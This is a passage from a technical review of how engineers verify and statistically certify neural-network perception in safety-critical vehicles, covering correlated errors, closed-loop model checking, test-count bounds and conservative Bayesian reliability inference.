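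A network that misses the sign in 10% of images is acceptable here only because the alert backs up an attentive pilot and the software has 12 chances to see each sign. The figure also assumes that errors are independent from one image to the next, and Pai concedes that consecutive images of a runway are not independent. He argues that the assumption is still legitimate for writing the requirements, because random errors lie between the best case, a network that is always right, and the worst, one that is always wrong. Developers must then verify the system on real, correlated image sequences.

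The argument holds for the requirement on whole signs but not for the one on single images. If its errors came in runs of 12, a network could meet the 10% limit per image and still miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the allowed rate. The evidence therefore has to come from complete approaches, and the 26,393 images can't replace them. To support a rate of one miss in 5,000 with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign. Pai's requirements also leave out false alarms and other kinds of signs, which he says makes them too optimistic.

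### Redundant channels

Pai describes the sign detector as a single channel, in which the failure of any element makes the whole function fail. This is the weakest arrangement, so its elements need stricter limits than those in a design with a backup. Adding a second camera and network could relax these limits, since both channels would have to fail at once, but the benefit depends on whether the same images are difficult for both.

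Suppose 99% of images are easy and each of two networks misreads 0.01% of them. The other 1% show fog or low sun, and each network misreads 10% of those. Each network then has a pmi of about 0.11%, or 1 in 900. Multiplying the two figures suggests that both will be wrong on about one image in 830,000. In fact, both are wrong on 1% of the difficult images, which comes to one image in 10,000 overall, or 83 times as many. In general:

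P(both wrong) = pmi₁ × pmi₂ + covariance of the two error rates across conditions

The covariance is positive when the same conditions are hard for both channels. Even this calculation assumes that the two networks' errors are independent within the fog. If the developers trained both networks on the same pictures, gaps in that data may cause them to fail on the same foggy images. In the extreme case, the second network adds no protection.

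A sensor that works on a different principle helps more. Low sun doesn't affect radar, for example, so the covariance from that source is close to zero, although a crash or a layer of mud could still disable both. Before multiplying probabilities in a fault tree, engineers need to measure how often both channels fail on the same scenes, or add the shared difficult conditions to the tree as a separate basic event.

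### Modelling the whole control loop

A fault tree has no good way to represent feedback. When an aircraft steers itself by camera, each correction changes the next image, so an error may cancel out or grow. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem in an experimental Boeing system that keeps aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. The system's network, TaxiNet, uses each image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading angle.

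Modelling every possible image would be infeasible, so the team replaced the camera and the network together with a table of error probabilities. They divided the taxiway into five bands and the aircraft's heading into straight, left and right. They then counted how often the network output each band or heading for each true one on 11,108 test images, which gave a table known as a confusion matrix. When the aircraft was heading straight, the network classified its heading correctly in 67.5% of cases and as left in 30.4%. When the aircraft was heading right, the network classified its heading as straight in 37.7% of cases.

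Păsăreanu and colleagues combined these probabilities and simple models of the controller and the aircraft's motion into a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. A program called a probabilistic model checker then computed the chance that the chain would reach a forbidden state, with the aircraft either more than eight metres from the centre line or more than 35 degrees off course.

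Multiplying out the chain's published probabilities by hand gives an aircraft that starts on the line and heading straight a 0.9% chance of leaving the taxiway and a 1.7% chance of turning too far within three control steps. The team also tried a runtime monitor that rejects an image when the network's internal values match a pattern associated with large errors, after which the system takes another image. The monitor accepted 82% of the test images, and on those the network's accuracy rose from 70% to 76% for heading and from 62% to 66% for position. With the monitor, the chance of leaving the taxiway within three steps falls to 0.4%, and the chance of turning too far falls to 0.8%. Developers could not have predicted from the accuracy figures alone that these modest gains would cut both risks by more than half.

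The absolute values are less trustworthy because the chain draws a fresh error at each step, based only on the aircraft's position and heading, so it cannot represent glare that lasts for several seconds. The monitor's figures have the same weakness. If the monitor rejects each image independently with a probability of 18%, the chance of ten rejections in a row, after which the system gives up, is about 3 in 100 million, but under lasting glare such a run might be fairly common.

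The table's entries are also only estimates. The network never reported "right" when the aircraft was heading left, so the chain gives this error a probability of zero. With 2,101 test images for that heading, the true probability could still be as high as about 0.14%, at 95% confidence. Păsăreanu and colleagues computed confidence intervals for the final result, but left out errors they had never observed. The calculation with intervals could not get past the first few steps in two hours, whereas the version without them covered a much longer run in under a tenth of a second.

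### Allowing for doubt about the error model

*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) replaces each probability in the table with an interval. In its example, a car brakes automatically for a stationary obstacle, and the chance of detecting the obstacle depends on the distance to it. The paper divides the distances into bins and computes a confidence interval for the detection rate in each. With 20 bins, each interval needs 99.75% confidence to give 95% confidence that all of them are right, because the 20 chances of being wrong, 0.25% each, can add up to 5%.

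These intervals cover the average detection rate in a bin, but the network may do worse at the far end of the bin than at the near end. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore fit a smooth curve to all the data and widen each interval by the amount the curve changes across the bin. A model checker then computes the lowest and highest probabilities of avoiding a collision that the widened intervals allow. They prove that the true probability lies between these bounds with the chosen confidence. The proof assumes that the curve doesn't understate the real change within a bin, and they leave examining that assumption to later work.

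The test of the method used a driving simulator and a widely used object detector. The model was built from 181,000 images collected over 500 approaches at a constant speed. The braking system then handled 500 approaches, each starting 50 metres away at 20 metres a second. The car crashed in 330 of them, which puts the true crash probability between 62% and 70% with 95% confidence. The bounds from the new method contained this range for every bin width tested. An older method that used single estimates instead of intervals never produced a range that included the true value. Intervals without the extra widening worked only when the bins were small.

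This is good evidence that ignoring uncertainty in the error table can give false assurance. Some of the new method's success comes from its wide bounds, particularly with large bins, and bounds that wide may be too loose to show that a system meets its target. The confidence intervals also treat the images as independent, although about 360 came from each approach. And a test in which two-thirds of the runs end in a crash can't show how the method performs when crashes are supposed to happen once in millions of approaches.

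### Checking the model in a new environment

An error table from one airport or city may be wrong for another. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, propose a check for this. The developer builds a model with intervals for the error rates, as Cleaveland's group did, and computes a lower bound on the probability of safe behaviour. The developer then collects labelled data in the new environment and calculates the probability that the error rates there lie inside those intervals. If this probability is high enough, the safety bound applies there too, with that probability as its confidence.

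The calculation is Bayesian. Peper and colleagues start by treating all possible error rates as equally likely, then update that belief with the new data. Suppose the original interval for the rate of missed obstacles in one bin was 3% to 7%. If the network misses 5 of 100 obstacles in the new environment, the probability that its true miss rate lies in that interval is only about 63%. If it misses 100 of 2,000, the observed rate is the same, but the probability is above 99.9%. A low probability can therefore mean either that the environment has changed or that the developer has too little data.

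Peper's group tested the check on a simulated route-following task and on "mountain car", a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Their version used a camera to estimate the car's position. They report that the check reliably distinguished familiar conditions from altered ones.

A developer must then combine the results for all the bins into one figure. Peper and colleagues recommend the median, because bins with few data would otherwise lower the overall confidence. The median is sensible for detecting a general change of environment but risky for a safety claim. Up to half the bins could be outside their intervals without affecting it, and these might be the ones in which the vehicle is closest to an obstacle. Their more cautious alternative is to take the lowest confidence of any bin, but this can still overstate the overall confidence,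 because the safety bound requires every bin to be within its interval at once. If 20 bins each have an independent 99% chance of being within their intervals, the chance that all 20 are is only 82%.

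## How many tests a failure-rate claim needs

Limits such as one missed sign in 5,000 are only useful if a developer can show that the network meets them. The most direct way is to run the network on inputs from real operation and count its mistakes. If a network has a pmi of p or worse, its chance of getting n independent images all right is at most (1 − p)ⁿ. An assessor who wants confidence C in the claim that the pmi is below p needs a test long enough to push this chance down to 1 − C. Solving for n gives the required number of images without a failure:

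n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For a pmi of 1 in 10,000 and 95% confidence, n is 29,956 images. When p is small, n is about 3/p at 95% confidence and 4.6/p at 99%. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more images, and a pmi ten times lower takes ten times as many.

The calculation for a failure rate per hour is similar. To support a claim of at most one failure per billion hours with 95% confidence, a developer needs about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

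Passing such a test does not mean that a network has a 95% probability of meeting the limit. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, distinguish that probability from the test's confidence level, and Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, show how much the two can differ. Suppose only 20% of the sensors submitted for testing meet the limit, and half of those pass. If the others are just over the limit, 5% of them also pass, so nearly 30% of the sensors that pass do not meet the limit.

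### When the network makes mistakes

A good network can easily fail a test that allows no mistakes. If the test allows up to k mistakes, it needs enough inputs that a network whose failure rate equals the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing. The table shows the smallest number of inputs, n, for a limit of 1 in 10,000.

| Failures allowed | Images needed | Chance of passing if the pmi is 1 in 20,000 | Chance of passing if the pmi is 1 in 100,000 |
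|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 39% | 97% |
| 10 | 170,000 | 77% | over 99.9% |

A network whose failure rate is half the allowed maximum fails the shortest test more than three times out of four. The longer tests reject such a network less often, but they need more inputs.

Developers have to choose a row before testing starts, because Berk and colleagues warn that adjusting the test's length to the number of errors seen biases the result. Suppose a developer plans to test 30,000 images, extends the test to 47,400 after one failure, and extends it again to 63,000 after a second. A network whose failure rate is exactly at the limit then has about a 9% chance of passing at one of the three stages, nearly double the intended 5%.

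### The limit found in 1993

Two papers from 1993 showed that tests of this kind can't support the strictest targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center considered a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just met this target would run for 10 billion hours on average before failing, which is about 1.14 million years of testing with one unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units. If the system handles ten inputs a second, the target allows one failure in about 360 trillion inputs.

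Butler and Finelli also examined whether developers could get round the problem by fixing each fault they find and extrapolating the improvement. They used data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

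Testing takes less time for a system that is rarely needed. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula cuts the 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. This helps with protection systems such as a reactor shutdown, but not with flight controls that read their sensors ten times a second. A neural network that processes camera images is in between, because developers can run stored images through it much faster than real time on many computers, but they still have to collect the images and determine the correct answer for each one.

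Littlewood and Strigini reached the same limit by a different route. They showed that an observer who starts with no opinion about a system, and then sees it run for t₀ hours without a failure, should give it this chance of running for another t hours:

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. The chance of another billion failure-free hours reaches 50% only after the observer has already seen a billion.

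They considered a target of one failure in a billion hours reasonable for one of many critical systems on an aircraft, because it gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years. But the same figures imply that the whole fleet flies only about 100 million hours in that time. Thirty such fleets would have to fly for 30 years without a failure to support the target with 95% confidence.

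Both arguments use only failure counts, so an assessor who also has strong prior evidence can support a stronger claim. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* says that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating SIL 4 software, although the standard also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Miles of driving

In *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016), Kalra and Paddock asked how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Their benchmark was American drivers' 2013 rates of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The table gives the miles needed at 95% confidence.

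| What the developer wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures in the test | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the human rate, if it is really 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

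A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. By 2015 Google's fleet had driven 1.3 million miles.

The figure of 275 million miles comes from the formula at the start of this section and applies only if nobody dies during the test. With one death, the distance rises to about 435 million miles, and with two to about 578 million. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would have only a 5% chance of completing the 275-million-mile test without a death. The other two rows need far more miles because estimating a rate or detecting a small difference requires many failures. For example, the developer has to observe about 96 failures to know a rate to within 20%.

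Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't use test-driving before release to prove that their cars cause fewer deaths. The argument is much weaker for injuries and crashes, and it doesn't apply to a fleet already in service. Three thousand robotaxis driving 250 miles a day cover 275 million miles in a year, but passengers and other road users bear the risk while the evidence accumulates. The benchmark also changes over time, since American roads had 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 and the rate had fallen by more than a third by 2013.

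### Conditions on the test

All these figures assume that the tests are independent, but frames from the same video are not. At ten images a second, a train's camera records 30,000 frames in 50 minutes. Suppose the network gets each block of 100 consecutive frames either all right or all wrong. The recording then amounts to only 300 independent tests, and a network with a pmi of exactly 1 in 10,000 has a 97% chance of passing them all, so a test designed to give 95% confidence gives only 3%. The developer could get independent images by taking one frame from each of 30,000 approaches to a signal, but a train that meets two red signals an hour would need 15,000 hours to collect them.

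Berk and colleagues deal with this problem in car sensors by counting each run of, say, three or more consecutive errors as one event, because a car's software usually ignores an error that lasts for only one measurement. If such events are rare and the test drive is long, the event counts in separate stretches are roughly independent.

The images must also come from the operational profile. For a target of one sensor error in 10 million hours, Berk and colleagues calculate that a test drive must last 19.2 million hours without an error. This is less than the 30 million hours in the classical formula because their Bayesian method starts from a different assumption about the unknown error rate. They divide the hours according to the weather in a hypothetical region, with 12.48 million in sunshine, 2.88 million each in rain and under cloud, and 0.96 million in snow. The same drive would be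 weaker evidence for a region with more snow.

About 300 of 30,000 images from railway line A have the sun in the lens, and low sun is five times as common on line B. If the network gets all 30,000 images from line A right, the developer can claim a pmi below 1 in 10,000 on that line. But all the remaining errors might be in low sun, where the error rate could still be 1%, so the pmi on line B could be as high as 1 in 2,000.

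Testing also requires knowing the right answer for every image. If a labeller wrongly marks the network's correct answer as an error, a second look will usually correct the mistake. An image that both the labeller and the network misread is more dangerous, because nobody has a reason to check it. If labellers overlook one in five of the network's errors, the failure-free test needs about 37,400 images instead of 30,000. Butler and Finelli pointed out that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it, which can cancel the benefit of running tests faster than real time.

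Finally, the network has to stay the same throughout the test, because results from the old version don't count toward a retrained one. If the network makes its first mistake on image 20,000 and the developer retrains it, the count goes back to zero. Littlewood and Strigini warn that in conventional software too, a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, and only another long run without failures can show that it hasn't. The developer also needs fresh images for the new test, at least if the old ones influenced the retraining.

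Zhao and colleagues mention a possible exception for whole vehicles. If a simple safety system without a neural network catches most of the network's errors, the vehicle's accident rate might stay roughly constant while developers update the network. They call this only a first approximation, because an updated network makes different errors and the safety system may catch fewer of them.

### Hoeffding's inequality and bounds from training data

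Developers sometimes use a more general result, Hoeffding's inequality, which also works when errors carry penalties anywhere between 0 and 1. For n independent inputs, it gives this upper limit on the pmi with probability at least 1 − δ:

pmi < observed error rate + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

For a margin of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, n has to be about 150 million, which is 5,000 times as many images as the failure-free test needs. With 30,000 failure-free images, this formula would support only the claim that the pmi is below 0.7%.

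Hoeffding's inequality requires so many images because its margin is the same for every error rate. Test results vary most for a network that is wrong half the time, and estimating its error rate to within 1 in 10,000 would take tens of millions of images by any method. Results vary much less for a network that is almost always right, but Hoeffding's inequality does not account for this. The empirical Bernstein bound, a refinement, uses the observed variation and needs about 86,000 images if there are no failures.

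Statisticians call these bounds distribution-free because they hold for any distribution of inputs. When every answer is either right or wrong, the failure-free formula also holds for any distribution, so a developer gains nothing from using Hoeffding's inequality instead. Both methods require independent images from the operational profile.

Bounds from statistical learning theory are more ambitious. They use the training data, so the developer needs no separate test set. But training selects a network because it does well on those data, and a bad network might be among the candidates that happen to do so. The bound therefore has to cover every network that training could have produced. With M candidates, the chance that at least one with a pmi above p gets all n training images right is at most M(1 − p)ⁿ. Keeping this below 5% requires roughly:

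n ≥ (ln M + 3) / p

A small network with a million parameters, each stored as 32 bits, has 2³²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. It would have to classify about 220 billion training images correctly to support a pmi of 1 in 10,000. EASA's example for objective LM-04 uses the VC dimension, a finer measure than this count of versions, but the bound is still too loose for large networks.

The same formula applies when developers try many networks on one test set. If they test 1,000 versions and keep one that makes no mistakes, they need about 99,000 images instead of 30,000.

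### Choosing which images to label

A railway can record millions of images in service and easily run the network on all of them, but labelling them takes a lot of work. *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy* (2023) notes that random sampling is inefficient for very accurate networks, because people spend nearly all their time labelling images that the network got right. The network's outputs, such as the score it gives its chosen answer, can help identify likely errors.

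One way to use them is stratified sampling, which divides the images into groups and samples some more heavily than others. In an invented example, 1% of the recorded images have low scores and contain 90% of the errors, and the overall pmi is 1 in 10,000. Both samples estimate the pmi with a standard error of about 20% of its value.

| Group | Error rate | Labels, random sample | Expected errors found | Labels, stratified sample | Expected errors found |
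|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low score (1% of images) | 0.9% | 2,500 | 22.5 | 9,700 | 87 |
| High score (99% of images) | 0.001% | 247,500 | 2.5 | 32,200 | 0.3 |
| Total | | 250,000 | 25 | 41,900 | 87 |

The stratified sample needs about a sixth of the labels and finds more than three times as many errors for the developers to study. Its raw error rate of 0.2% is far too high, so the developer weights each group's error rate by the group's share of all images:

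estimated pmi = 0.01 × (error rate, low scores) + 0.99 × (error rate, high scores)

With these weights the estimate is unbiased, which means that it would be right on average over many repeated samples.

Another method gives each image its own chance of selection. If a sample contains n draws from an archive of N images, and qᵢ is the chance of choosing image i on each draw, each error found adds 1 / (n · N · qᵢ) to the estimate. Errors on images less likely to be chosen count for more, which exactly offsets their lower chance of selection. Every image needs some chance of selection, including those on which the network seems certain. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) introduced DeepEST, a sampling method designed to find errors and correct for the unequal selection. The sampling in *DeepSample* (2024) is also designed to give a precise, unbiased estimate while finding as many failures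 as possible with a fixed number of labels. Both estimates apply to the archive, so the archive must represent the operational profile.

Measured savings are smaller than the sixfold saving in the example. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) describes a method that uses the values inside the network to select a small sample resembling the full set of operational images. In experiments with LeNet, VGG and ResNet image classifiers, it needed about half as many labels as random sampling for the same precision. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) combines groups with unequal selection to estimate the error rate of classifiers in service. It compares unbiased methods by their variance, so a method that is twice as efficient has half the variance for the same number of labels.

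These savings apply to estimates of the pmi, and they largely disappear when the developer needs an upper bound from a test without failures. Suppose the stratified sample of 41,900 images contains no errors. Unless the developer has other evidence about where errors occur, the network's errors could all be among the high-scoring images, and the sample includes only 32,200 of those. The 95% bound is then about 1 in 10,800, whereas a random sample of 41,900 images without a failure gives 1 in 14,000. No other division into groups does better than the random sample, because any group with fewer labels than its proportional share could contain all the errors. The railway supplier's claim of fewer than one error in 10,000 images still needs at least about 30,000 labels, however well the network's scores predict its known mistakes.

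## Combining test results with prior evidence

Under the tests described so far, a supplier who has verified, simulated and reviewed a network needs the same 30,000 failure-free images as one who has done none of this. Bayesian inference lets an assessor count the earlier work. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of the pfd before testing. The assessor then multiplies the weight of each value by the chance that a system with that pfd would produce the observed results, and rescales the weights to add up to one. The result is the posterior.

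The simplest prior is uniform, with every pfd from 0 to 1 equally likely. After n demands without a failure, the weight of a value p is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging the chance of passing t more demands over these weights gives:

P(next t demands pass) = ∫(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵗ dp / ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp = (n + 1) / (n + t + 1)

With a uniform prior on the probability of misclassification per image (pmi), a network that has classified a million images correctly has about a 50% chance of classifying the next million correctly. This matches Littlewood and Strigini's result for hours of operation. The uniform prior hardly reduces the amount of testing the supplier needs. Reaching 95% confidence that the pmi is below 1 in 10,000 takes 29,955 failure-free images, one fewer than in the classical test.

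### Why a convenient prior can mislead

The uniform prior is only one way to express a lack of opinion. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on values near 0 and 1. An assessor could also spread belief evenly over orders of magnitude, so that a pfd between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 is as likely as one between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The table compares these priors on two sets of invented test results.

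| Prior | Expected pfd after 100 failures in 1 million demands | Confidence in a pfd below 1 in 10,000 after 10,000 demands without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.010 × 10⁻⁴ | 63% |
| Jeffreys | 1.005 × 10⁻⁴ | 84% |
| Even over orders of magnitude, from 10⁻⁷ to 1 | 1.000 × 10⁻⁴ | 97% |

The choice of prior hardly matters after 100 failures, but after none it moves the confidence from 63% to 97% without any new evidence about the system. Zhao and colleagues raise this objection in their study of road testing. Most assessors cannot justify a complete prior distribution, so they choose a mathematically convenient one, which brings in assumptions they never meant to make. These assumptions can decide the result because a safety-critical system that is fit for use will rarely fail in testing.

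### Searching for the worst prior

Bishop and colleagues introduced conservative Bayesian inference in 2011 to avoid this problem. The assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence can support. Infinitely many complete priors are consistent with these beliefs, and the method finds the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion after the tests. In their 2020 safety framework, Zhao and colleagues list four kinds of belief that the method can use.

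| Belief before testing | In symbols |
|---|---|
| The expected pfd is at most m | E[pfd] ≤ m |
| The pfd is at most e, with confidence T | P(pfd ≤ e) = T |
| The system never fails, with confidence T | P(pfd = 0) = T |
| The system will pass n demands with probability at least g | E[(1 − pfd)ⁿ] ≥ g |

The conclusion can be an expected probability of failure on demand (pfd), a confidence that the pfd meets a required bound, or the chance of passing the next t demands. Each combination of beliefs and conclusion needs its own mathematical proof, and researchers have not worked out all of them. Adding beliefs makes the conclusion less pessimistic. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) points out that the method becomes ordinary Bayesian inference if the evidence justifies a complete prior.

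Some confidence that a program has no faults makes a large difference to its predicted reliability. Suppose an assessor is 50% sure that a program has none. After a million successes, the most pessimistic prior consistent with that belief gives an 83% chance of another million without failure, compared with 50% under the uniform prior. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues discuss such claims for conventional software, where they may help to assess the chance that a system will never fail in its lifetime. A classifier that has misclassified some representative test images can't be perfect, so a prior for a perception network usually has to use a bound on the failure probability that is above zero.

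### A worked case

Suppose an assessor is confident with probability T that a system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most e, and the requirement is a looser bound, r. After the system passes n tests, the confidence that it meets the requirement is A / (A + B), where A is the probability that the system meets the requirement and passes the tests, and B is the probability that it passes without meeting the requirement. The worst prior consistent with the assessor's belief makes A as small as possible and B as large as possible.

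The belief T has to lie somewhere between 0 and e. It adds least to A at e itself, where the system is least likely to pass. The remaining belief, 1 − T, can lie anywhere above e. It does most damage just above r, where it counts against the system but the system is still as likely as possible to pass. The worst prior therefore consists of two points, and the lowest confidence is:

T(1 − e)ⁿ / [T(1 − e)ⁿ + (1 − T)(1 − r)ⁿ]

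For example, if T = 0.9, e = 1 in 100,000, r = 1 in 10,000 and n = 10,000, a system with failure rate e passes all n tests with a probability of 90.5%, and one with failure rate r does so with a probability of 36.8%. Weighting these probabilities by T and 1 − T gives 0.814 and 0.037, so the confidence is 0.814 / (0.814 + 0.037), or about 96%.

The 10,000 images raise the confidence only from 90% to 96%, so most of the final confidence comes from T. Whatever the prior, the images multiply the odds that the requirement is met by 2.46.

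| Prior confidence T | Confidence after 10,000 failure-free images | Failure-free images needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 57,000 |
| 50% | 71% | 33,000 |
| 90% | 96% | 8,300 |
| 99% | 99.6% | none |

The method needs fewer images than the classical test only if T is above about 56%. The comparison is loose, since classical confidence isn't the probability that the system meets the requirement. The saving also disappears if r is close to e. With T = 0.9 and a requirement of 1.1 in 100,000, the method would need 747,000 images from the supplier, and the classical test 272,000. No number of tests can support a requirement stricter than e, because the stated belief allows a pfd of exactly e.

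Which prior is worst depends on the measure the assessor is calculating. The expected pfd is highest when the doubt is placed at a value that changes with the length of the test. Zhao and colleagues warn that using the worst prior for one measure to calculate another gives an optimistic answer. In the example, after 1,000 images, the worst prior for the expected pfd would give 96% confidence that the requirement is met, but the lowest confidence consistent with the stated beliefs is 91%.

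If the network gets even one of the 10,000 images wrong, confidence in the claim drops sharply. The prior belief that the pfd is at most e then supports the claim least if the pfd is at its lowest possible value, because a nearly perfect network would hardly ever have made that error. The assessor therefore also has to state a lower limit for the pfd. Confidence falls from 96% to about 2% with a limit of 1 in 10 million, to about 20% with a limit of 1 in a million, and to zero with no limit above zero.

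### Where a network's prior could come from

To link the prior to the work of developing a network, Zhao and colleagues divide its pmi into three parts:

pmi = estimation error + approximation error + Bayes error

The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve, given that people label some images differently. The approximation error is the gap between that rate and the error rate of the best network with the chosen architecture (the number and arrangement of its layers). The estimation error is the gap between the error rates of that best network and the one training produced. If the best possible classifier misread 0.05% of images, the best network with this architecture 0.2% and the trained network 0.5%, the Bayes error would be 0.05%, the approximation error 0.15% and the estimation error 0.3%.

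Developers deal with the Bayes error when they define the task and collect data, with the approximation error when they choose an architecture, and with the estimation error in training. Zhao and colleagues compare the goal of eliminating the last two errors to the goal of producing fault-free conventional software. They suggest that an assessor might have some prior confidence that developers have eliminated both errors.

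Dividing the error into three parts helps to organise the evidence, but the size of each part remains unknown. Test data can measure only their sum, because nobody knows the error rate of the best possible network or classifier. Zhao and colleagues cite research on training methods that find the best possible settings, but that research concerns the fit to the training data, and a network that fits those data perfectly can still misread new images.

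Their worked example uses proofs of local robustness instead. Suppose the inputs are points on a line, all equally likely, and a verification program proves that the network gives one constant answer in an interval around each of many labelled points. If these intervals cover 98% of the line, and the answer is correct throughout each of them, the pmi can't exceed 2%. But the verification program may be faulty, or the true label may change within an interval. If the assessor's total doubt about these two assumptions is 1 − T, the resulting belief is P(pmi ≤ 2%) = T, which is the form the method needs.

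Coverage is the main difficulty for camera images. A new photograph of a red signal will almost never be within 1% of an old one at every pixel, so proofs like the railway supplier's cover almost no future images, and the bound is close to 100%. Dividing the input space into cells and estimating the error rate in each may give a more useful prior, but this requires further assumptions.

### Whether the evidence can justify a number

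Even if the coverage were good enough, the assessor would still need a value for T, and Zhao and colleagues admit that justifying one rigorously is an open challenge. They suggest using structured expert judgement and statistics on how often verification tools are wrong. They also note that every safety case involves similar judgements, whether stated or not.

One way to set a lower bound on T is to add up the doubts and subtract the total from 100%. An assessor who is 97% sure of the verification program, 95% sure of the labels and 95% sure of the operational profile can claim a T of at least 87%. With that value, the 10,000 images in the worked case give 94% confidence instead of 96%. But each of the three percentages needs justification, and experts' overconfidence in any of them would inflate the result.

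A track record would be better evidence. In their road-testing study, Zhao and colleagues propose starting from the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that proved to be free of safety faults after long use, and then lowering that share to be cautious. For the worked case, this would mean finding out how many comparable networks had a pmi of at most 1 in 100,000. Supporting a share of 90% with 95% confidence would require testing 29 such networks and having all of them pass. Each test would take about 300,000 failure-free images, or 8.7 million in total, and the resulting record would save about 22,000 images on the next network. If an industry reused the record many times, it might save more images than it took to build, but only for networks similar enough to those 29, and nobody has established how similar they must be.

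Conventional software has the same gap. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, notes that nobody expects safety-critical software to reveal faults after development or to fail in operation, so counting faults or failures can't show whether a standard works. He proposes experiments to test the theory used to predict failure-free operation from confidence that the software is fault-free.

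At present, an assessor can defend a value such as T = 0.9 as a considered judgement, but not as a measurement. In the worked case's table, if one expert chooses 90% and another 50%, the same test results leave them at 96% and 71%. The calculation is still useful because the experts have to state their disagreement. Images that helped to set T can't be counted again among the n test images.

### An application to self-driving cars

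The road-testing study applies the method to the mileage question that Zhao and colleagues took from Kalra and Paddock. The required death rate is again that of human driving in the United States, and the developer aims for a rate 100 times lower. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car has achieved that aim needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as a human driver. The classical calculation requires 275 million. An assessor who starts out only 10% confident needs 476 million.

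The 90% confidence would have to come mainly from a simple safety system without a neural network, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. Even so, 90% confidence that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver is a very strong belief to hold before any road testing.

A death during the test largely removes the advantage. After one death, supporting a rate of one death in 243 million miles with 95% confidence takes 1.15 billion miles with a uniform prior, and 3.88 billion with the conservative method, even at 90% prior confidence. The 3.88 billion figure depends on the lower limit on the death rate, which the study sets at one death in a quadrillion miles to allow for events such as a tyre failing on a motorway. With a limit of one in a trillion, it would be about 2.2 billion.

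The study also covers how far the driving record of an old version can count as evidence for a new one, or the record from one city for another. The assessor then needs a second belief, the confidence that the new version is no worse than the old. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. At 99% confidence, it needs about 19 million miles of its own, and at 80%, it needs about 170 million.

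The last figure is higher than the 69 million that the old version needed from scratch, because the assessor's only belief about the new version's safety is how it compares with the old one's. A developer who retrains a network could use this method to keep some of the earlier evidence, if they can show that retraining rarely makes such networks worse.

### Tests that depend on each other

All these results assume that failures on different demands are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that dependence can have a very large effect, although Zhao and colleagues had expected in 2020 that it would matter little. The paper's model has two unknowns, the pfd and the probability λ that one failure is followed by another. Demands are independent if λ equals the pfd, but if λ is higher,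 failures cluster, and so do successes. If λ = 1, the system always repeats its first result. A system with a pfd of 1 in 10,000 then has a 99.99% probability of passing any number of tests, so a longer test provides no more evidence than a single demand.

In one calculation, three hypothetical assessors were between 60% and 83% sure that a system's probability of failure on demand was at most 1 in 10,000. Each also had a 5% suspicion that failures cluster. As failure-free tests accumulated, the lowest confidence consistent with each assessor's beliefs rose at first, peaked and then fell towards zero. Under the usual assumption of independence, it would have risen towards certainty. A suspicion that failures are spread more evenly than chance would predict had no noticeable effect.

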